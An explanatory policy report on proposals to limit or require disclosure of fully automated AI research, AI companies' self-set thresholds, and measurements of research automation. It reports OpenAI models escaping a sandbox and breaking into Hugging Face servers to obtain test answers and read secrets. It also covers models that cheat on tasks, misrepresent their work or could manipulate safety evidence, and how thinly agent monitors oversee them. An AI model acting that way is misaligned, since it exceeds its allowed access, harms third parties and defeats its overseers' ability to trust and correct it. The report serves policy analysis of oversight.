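# Proposals to Restrict or Require Disclosure of Fully Automated AI Research

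## What fully automated AI research is and why lawmakers care

Fully automated AI research is research on artificial intelligence in which AI systems do every step, including choosing what to study, without needing people. No company has reported reaching that point. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now give their own models a large and growing share of designing, training and testing new ones. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models lead 26 percent of its research and development while people supervise, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

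Most proposed rules for fully automated AI research date from June 2026 or later. Legislators in California, the US Congress and the United Kingdom have made proposals, as have policy groups. Some would require companies to report how much of their research is automated, while others would limit or ban the automation. All of them need to distinguish automated research from ordinary use of AI tools, which is hard even for a single project.

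### One project, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of an AI safety project in which Claude agents (copies of the model that run code and work through long tasks) studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, reports that two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

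A project like this has six steps, and an AI system can assist with, lead, or work alone on each one. It assists when a person does the task and the AI does parts of it. It leads when it does most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. It works alone when no person is needed for the result to go forward.

To help choose a research question, an assisting model might summarize the literature and list open problems for a researcher to pick from. A leading model would draw up the whole agenda, subject to the researcher's veto. A model working alone would pick the problem and commit compute to it without anyone's approval. Anthropic's agents did none of this; people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

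The agents did, however, design every experiment alone. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and passed findings to one another. Agents that only assisted would have checked a human's plan for flaws, and agents that led would have submitted their own plan to a human before spending anything on it.

Coding is the most automated step of AI research. A model assists when it finishes a function an engineer has started, and leads when it turns a short request into a working program that the engineer reviews. When it works alone, its code enters the company's codebase without human review, though another AI may check it.

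Running the experiment is more than clerical work, because runs cost money and they crash. An assisting model watches the logs and reports failures, while a leading model repairs them itself. In one case at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and in about two hours Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag. A model working alone would also decide how much compute the experiment deserves and when to give up on it.

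The next step is interpreting the result. A model that only assists may do no more than draw a chart. A model that leads the work writes the analysis, and a person checks it against the data. If the model works alone, the company acts on its conclusion without that check. This requires a lot of trust. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) points out that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. The paper is the fullest statement of the case for concern, and its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

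The last step is deciding what comes next. An assisting model suggests follow-ups, and a leading one picks the next experiment while a person can still stop it. A model working alone turns the result into the next question and starts the project again with no person involved, which is called a closed research loop. Whether current models could sustain such a loop is disputed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. In April 2026, its best model beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, as judged by another model. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which agents worked on the questions behind unpublished conference submissions and the human researchers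 graded them. The agents managed the engineering but were bad at choosing hypotheses and at recognizing that an approach had failed.

A legal definition most needs to distinguish AI that leads research from AI that works alone, but the difference is small. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Anthropic measures itself on that scale, on which leading means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises and approves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this definition does not require the human to understand the work. A company could therefore move from AI-led work to nearly full automation without changing its procedures, because the approvals had become a formality.

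### Full automation and self-improvement

Task automation, in which AI does some of the steps in AI research, has been going on for years. Full automation means that AI does all of them. Recursive self-improvement is a possible result of the research, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. A fully automated laboratory might not produce this result, because it might work on problems that don't make models more capable, or find so little that each successor is barely better than the last.

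Fortune found that some companies apply the phrase to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only to a process that runs without people. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Fortune that the broader sense describes nothing new, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic uses the strict sense, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, deliberately covers everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it. A statute with the broad definition would cover every developer that uses a coding assistant, while one with the strict definition might not cover anyone until the process was well under way.

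The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Ord points out that Good only implies the repeated process, in which each machine builds a successor that is better at building machines. The paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so Good was not offering the argument as a reason to hold back.

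The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, it is unclear how much better the new machine would be, how long the design would take or what it would cost.

### Why the last few percent matter

Suppose a project takes people 100 days. AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does that share *k* times faster. People still need 100 × (1 − *a*) days for their part, and the AI needs 100 × *a*/*k* days for its own. Dividing the old time by the new gives

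speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, from a 1967 argument about parallel processors. The example below applies it to an AI that works 100 times faster than people.

| Share automated | Days people need | Days the AI needs | Speed-up | Limit for an infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | about 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | about 9 | 10 |
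| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | about 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | none |

If AI works 100 times faster than people and does 99 percent of the work, the remaining human work takes up about half the total time, and automating it would roughly double the speed. If AI worked 1,000 times faster than people, 99 percent automation would give a speed-up of about 91, while full automation would give 1,000. Better models therefore increase the benefit of removing the last person, who is likely to be the one checking the work. Anthropic is already seeing the start of this, as human code review has become its new bottleneck.

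Amdahl's law also gives reason to doubt some large claims. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a stage that takes a fifth of the total time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and no improvement to the stage could raise that factor above 1.25. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to AI-assisted work in general. In its account, the speedup is limited by the work that is new enough to need human thought, which extra agents do not shorten.

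The formula is a simplification. Real projects do not run one step at a time, and a laboratory with fast AI may try many more ideas instead of finishing the same one sooner. Most importantly, the formula ignores compute. Experiments occupy machines for hours or months however skilled the researcher is, and Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. Suppose 30 of the 100 days are machine time that cannot be shortened, and AI does the other 70 days' work 100 times faster. The project then takes 30.7 days, so even with no people involved it runs only a little over 3 times faster.

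The formula also describes a single project, whereas each new generation of models can raise both the share automated and the speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built a model with that feedback. Some tasks always remain for people, so full automation never arrives, but progress can still run away if the human share shrinks and AI labor gets cheaper, both fast enough. This happened in 49 percent of simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes more efficient: progress ran away in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Like the formula, the model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the 49 percent figure is weak evidence about the world as a whole. For lawmakers, the more useful finding may be that nothing special happens when the human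 share reaches zero, so a rule that applies only from that point could come late.

### The main reason for doubt

The best reason to doubt that automated research would lead to runaway progress is that each improvement in AI tends to be harder to find than the last, and testing it takes compute, which AI cannot add by improving its own software. Automated researchers can produce more ideas than the available chips can test.

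The effect of automating AI research depends on whether more research labor can substitute for more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity of substitution from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If it is above 1, labor can replace compute and AI may keep accelerating its own development. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute stalls that acceleration. Their basic model gave 2.58. A second model, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that extra labor can't make up for missing experiments. The two models gave these opposite results on the same 27 data points, and the data are rough. For instance, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third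 as much compute on research as on training.

Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of compute would slow progress. They are more confident that automated research could overcome the difficulty of finding new ideas, citing estimates under which research effort, once fully automated, would grow fast enough to outpace diminishing returns. If those estimates held and neither compute nor anything else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

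As of September 2026, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research did not seem to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to accelerate with no added people or chips. They roughly estimated that the actual figure had been 9 percent since coding agents came into use, and that it was rising. AI companies hold the data that would settle the matter, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. That data would be useful both to people who fear runaway acceleration and to people who doubt it will happen.

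### What worries lawmakers

Even a temporary acceleration could outpace the people responsible for oversight. Ord expects faster AI research to speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction, and larger jumps between models would take away the chance to learn from the mistakes of intermediate models. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

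Another concern, which does not depend on an intelligence explosion, is that people will stop understanding what they build. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI will produce more work than people can review long before that work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If no one reads the work, a model with bad aims could not only spoil an experiment but also shape its successors, which could in turn shape theirs. Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral exam in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI help, and stop work on it if they cannot.

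Secrecy makes both problems worse. A company uses its strongest models for its own research first, a practice called internal deployment, and may never release them. Legal duties that begin at public release do not cover this use. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal research use poorly or do not specify what companies must report.

Several bills cite an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, with some of their usual refusals reduced for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped a test environment with no direct internet access through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says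 its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, reported the news on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers. The damage was wider than the first account suggested. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

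The agents were cheating on a test, not doing automated AI research. Their cheating matters to the debate because one of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that takes effect at release would not have covered it.

### The possible duties

Ord lists the forms that restrictions could take, from careful monitoring through speed limits on capability to enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches. The 2026 proposals cover much the same range. The lightest is a disclosure duty, which requires a company to report facts about its automation, either to a government in confidence or to the public. A cap limits the amount or share of compute that may go to automated research. A company subject to a license requirement needs permission before it starts. A pause, or moratorium, stops the work until a set date or until someone certifies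 that a stated condition has been met, such as proof that people can still control the systems, while a ban has no end date.

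## The thresholds AI companies set for themselves

Each of these duties needs a threshold at which it begins, and AI companies themselves wrote some of the most specific ones for automated research. These thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, in which a company lists the dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of capability. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from the research institute GovAI, counts them among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, which now give such frameworks legal force.

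A threshold for automated research is harder to write than one for help with biological weapons, because it concerns a whole laboratory as well as a single model. Companies have tried thresholds based on whether AI could replace their researchers, whether progress has sped up by some factor, and how quickly a new generation of models arrives.

### Replacing the researchers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has a threshold for AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work" of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to measure and partly because faster AI research would make the dangers in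 the other fields arrive sooner.

Either of two conditions would meet Anthropic's threshold. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The most direct evidence would be a large research program that agents ran as well as people do. But the policy doesn't require that experiment, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would settle the question. In November 2026, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing those scientists and engineers.

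Anthropic used to have a lower threshold as well. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research in two, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper was a dramatic acceleration of progress. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the current version no longer includes the entry-level threshold. A model that could do a new hire's job but not a senior scientist's would have crossed the old threshold, but it would not meet the replacement condition. Anthropic previously had to argue in writing that such a model would not pursue harmful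 aims of its own, and part of that requirement survives in the current policy's separate entry on sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar threshold. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any" could mean at least one team or every team, and AI might be able to replace one team years before it could replace them all.

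The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model is High for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. A company could reach the High level with people still making every decision, because that level measures how much a model helps researchers rather than whether it replaces them.

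### Speeding up progress by a stated factor

Anthropic's other condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The company must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve. It compares that rate with two baselines: the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips. Finally, the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

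Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together act like a ninefold increase in scale. A second year at the same pace multiplies that by nine again, so a company that fits both years into one would have an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to double the rate, because progress also depends on compute.

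Anthropic has had to clarify this condition twice. The February 2026 rewrite referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in the models. In July it addressed a harder case, in which a chip shortage would halve the pace of progress without AI, but AI tools bring it back to the old pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress without making it faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because whatever was slowing research might continue to offset the help from AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

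That decision fits Anthropic's stated purpose of capturing the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But a company could hand most of its research to AI, and its staff could stop understanding the results, without crossing the threshold, as long as progress stayed steady and the models could not replace everyone.

Google DeepMind's corresponding threshold is reached when the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The 2025 version doesn't define "substantially", so Google decides how much faster progress must be.

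Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is over. The word "expect" in Anthropic's definition matters because it lets the company act on a forecast before the scores change. However, outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a test score.

### Finishing a model generation in less time

OpenAI's other sign of the Critical level is a full generation of model improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Evidence that the threshold had been crossed would be the dates when models were ready and a judgment that the jumps were equally large.

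A May 2026 essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the second part has no agreed method. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement precisely enough to compare one release with another, or said how many months count as several. The essay also objects that the threshold comes too late. At five times the old speed, seven months of research would produce almost three years' worth of progress before the threshold was officially crossed. The essay contrasts this fivefold figure with Anthropic's twofold one. The comparison is fair as to timing, but OpenAI's figure refers to the calendar time between generations and Anthropic's to the growth of capabilities over a year.

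The essay proposes a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that its models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. This measure, called a "time horizon", comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Outsiders could check this rule more easily, and it would not need a baseline year. But a time horizon measures how long a task a model can handle rather than how much faster research has become, and the testers would need a supply of two-month tasks, which are expensive to write.

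### What the companies promised to do

The promises have become less strict. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

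The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers. It will also try to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. It plans to test Claude's behavior systematically, including by examining the model's internal workings. It also wants its own testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic will publish its progress in risk reports, which at least one external party will review.

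The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic warns that AI may by then be doing much of the analysis behind the safety case, so reviewers should consider that a model could have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 already includes a section for Claude's own review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

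Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It promises to delay development in two situations. If it has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. It does not promise to wait in a close race where some competitors are careless, which is when a halt would hurt it most, although it says it would strongly consider pausing.

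OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter as written. At the High level, OpenAI does not release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. For self-improvement, it said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In its account of the 2025 revision, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

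Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a review of the safety case before the release of a model that reaches one of the framework's thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For automated research, the framework extended that review to large-scale internal deployment. It recommends stronger security at the level where AI can replace a team than at the level where AI only speeds up progress.

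Covering internal use addresses an earlier criticism. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found that rules for the internal use of advanced AI appeared to be absent, and asked companies to extend their frameworks to it and to write a safety document before first using a model internally. Anthropic's current policy partly meets these requests. Its risk reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that decision, so the model may already have been in use for some time.

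### Anthropic declares its threshold met

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it had not met the threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the unredacted version, Anthropic was even less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that that version's central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible.

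METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026, after reading the unredacted version. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold, because one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking it had not.

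Anthropic changed its position five days after that review. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to file a prospectus describing the risks to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected rather than the performance of its current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

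One day earlier, in Mythos 5.2's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), Anthropic had written that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible, because the system card's concerns a particular model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from METR's published assessment.

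It is unclear which duties the declaration triggered. Several of the strongest duties, including the promises about delay, apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated research threshold. Anthropic had concluded that its research was crossing the threshold but said that its newest model had not. The promise to delay if Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop", so that promise might apply, but only with clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. In the filing, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

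Anthropic had already begun some of the planned measures, launching its ambitious security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met its goal for internal testers on October 6, almost three months early, using an automated system that it compared with bug bounties run between April and September. The comparison covered only its safeguards against biological weapons, a narrower test than the policy's wording suggests. On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, condemned the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. These accounts mention no halt to development.

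### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its work, though for different reasons. On August 18, 2026, four weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, Axios reported. A wider pause ran from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explains that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since then it has run frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

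The September pause shows that a leading company can stop for eleven days when it has a concrete reason. A containment failure prompted that pause, so it does not show that a capability threshold would produce the same result. Such a failure is also easier to recognize than a fivefold acceleration.

Cybersecurity, another danger that OpenAI tracks, offers a closer comparison. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had Critical cyber capabilities, after rating earlier models only High. That is a more cautious standard of proof, since the company did not wait until it was sure. If OpenAI applied it to self-improvement, uncertainty about whether one jump between models was as large as another would be a reason to act.

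### Who judges the limit

The main criticism of all these thresholds is that each company defines its own limit, measures how close it is, decides whether it has crossed it, and can then rewrite it. The essay on OpenAI's red line notes that self-improvement was the only danger in the GPT-5.5 system card that no external evaluator had assessed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

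Anthropic has added external review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve their selection. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and can publish their disagreements. The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August report, and urged it to do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. According to METR, it could publicly disagree with Anthropic about the threshold, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what it wrote.

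Some of the companies' reasons for their revisions are good. Anthropic says that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid and that the science of testing models was too immature to say in advance which tests would matter. Its main argument for dropping the unconditional promise is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen." The argument is weaker if a leading company's pause would put pressure on its competitors or persuade governments to act, and the policy includes no estimate of either effect.

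Anthropic's declaration is some evidence against the suspicion that a company will always find itself just below its own limit, because Anthropic made it shortly before a share sale, when bad news was costly. But a company can be liable for a prospectus that misleads investors, which may explain why the decision appeared there and why Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

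The companies' most specific promises may not be legally binding. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. A regulator may therefore have to read two sets of definitions to distinguish what a company must do about automated research from what it has said it will do.

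Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the more modest proposal that companies adopt common limits, with each committing not to cross one until it had reached a stated milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. One of his measures is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower number means a better model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own figures. Kaplan agreed that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but argued that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss doesn't reflect the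 later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model much better at AI research in that stage without getting closer to the limit.

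## Measuring automation: company figures and METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can act on a threshold only if it knows when it has reached it, and a regulator can enforce one only if someone outside the company can check. The share of research that AI does and the resulting speedup need separate measurements. A laboratory could give most of its tasks to AI and gain little speed because its experiments are waiting for chips, or gain a lot of speed while people still lead every project. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI does. In November, METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's progress has become.

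### Anthropic's automation index

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic measured AI's share of the research on Epoch AI's scale. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At level 4, AI leads the work, and at level 5, the work needs no people.

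According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models assigned the automation level.

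In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Whether a law that applied once AI did half of the research would cover Anthropic therefore depends on what counts. The law would already apply if collaboration counted. Anthropic would be about halfway to the threshold if only AI-led work counted, and far below it if only fully autonomous work did. AI-led work grew this much in six months, so most of the growth could fall between two annual reports.

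An obvious weakness of the index is that Claude graded Claude's own contribution. A grader that relies on written records could accept an agent's misleading account of what it did. The records may also miss human work. If a researcher changes a project's direction in a hallway conversation, there may be no trace of it in Slack, which would make the human share look smaller than it was. People could check the index by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

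Anthropic's oversight figures show that AI-led work can get little supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. One automated system checks actions before agents take them, and it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions that month. Another reads transcripts of finished work and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which people review about 50. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a November report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calculates from these figures that human safety reviewers see at most about one transcript in a million. The researcher who requested the work may also look at it, but hardly anyone else does.

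Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor these measurements, verify safety practices and report incidents. This would partly answer the objection to self-grading if the evaluators could see the underlying tasks and publish their findings.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI uses the same list of research tasks but, according to Pistillo and colleagues, publishes how often its agents succeed at each category of task instead of automation levels. Automation levels measure how much work a company has handed over to its agents, which may not match how well the agents can do that work. A company may keep people on a task that its agents could do well, or hand over a task that they do badly in order to save time. OpenAI's figures are therefore better for predicting which tasks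 it could automate next, while Anthropic's are better for judging whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold based on current practice.

OpenAI also reported in November that its research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Ratios like this one soon stop being useful, because a single project can raise them greatly without changing who makes the decisions. To resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person at least 3,500 years to read. The share of code that AI writes is also a limited measure, because it has almost no room left to rise. Claude already writes more than 90 percent of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase.

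### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR investigated whether, and by how much, AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed staff surveys and data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. One contributor, Parker Whitfill, also co-wrote the 2025 study of whether a shortage of compute would stall automated research.

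METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the uncertainty high and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

For this estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

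The interval accounts for noise in the data but not for analysts' choices about how to use the data. When METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and support the smaller figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

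A faster trend doesn't show what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is twice as fast and 80 percent of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That would meet the threshold in Anthropic's own rule, which is a doubling to which AI has contributed substantially, but would fall just short of a threshold that required AI alone to double the rate.

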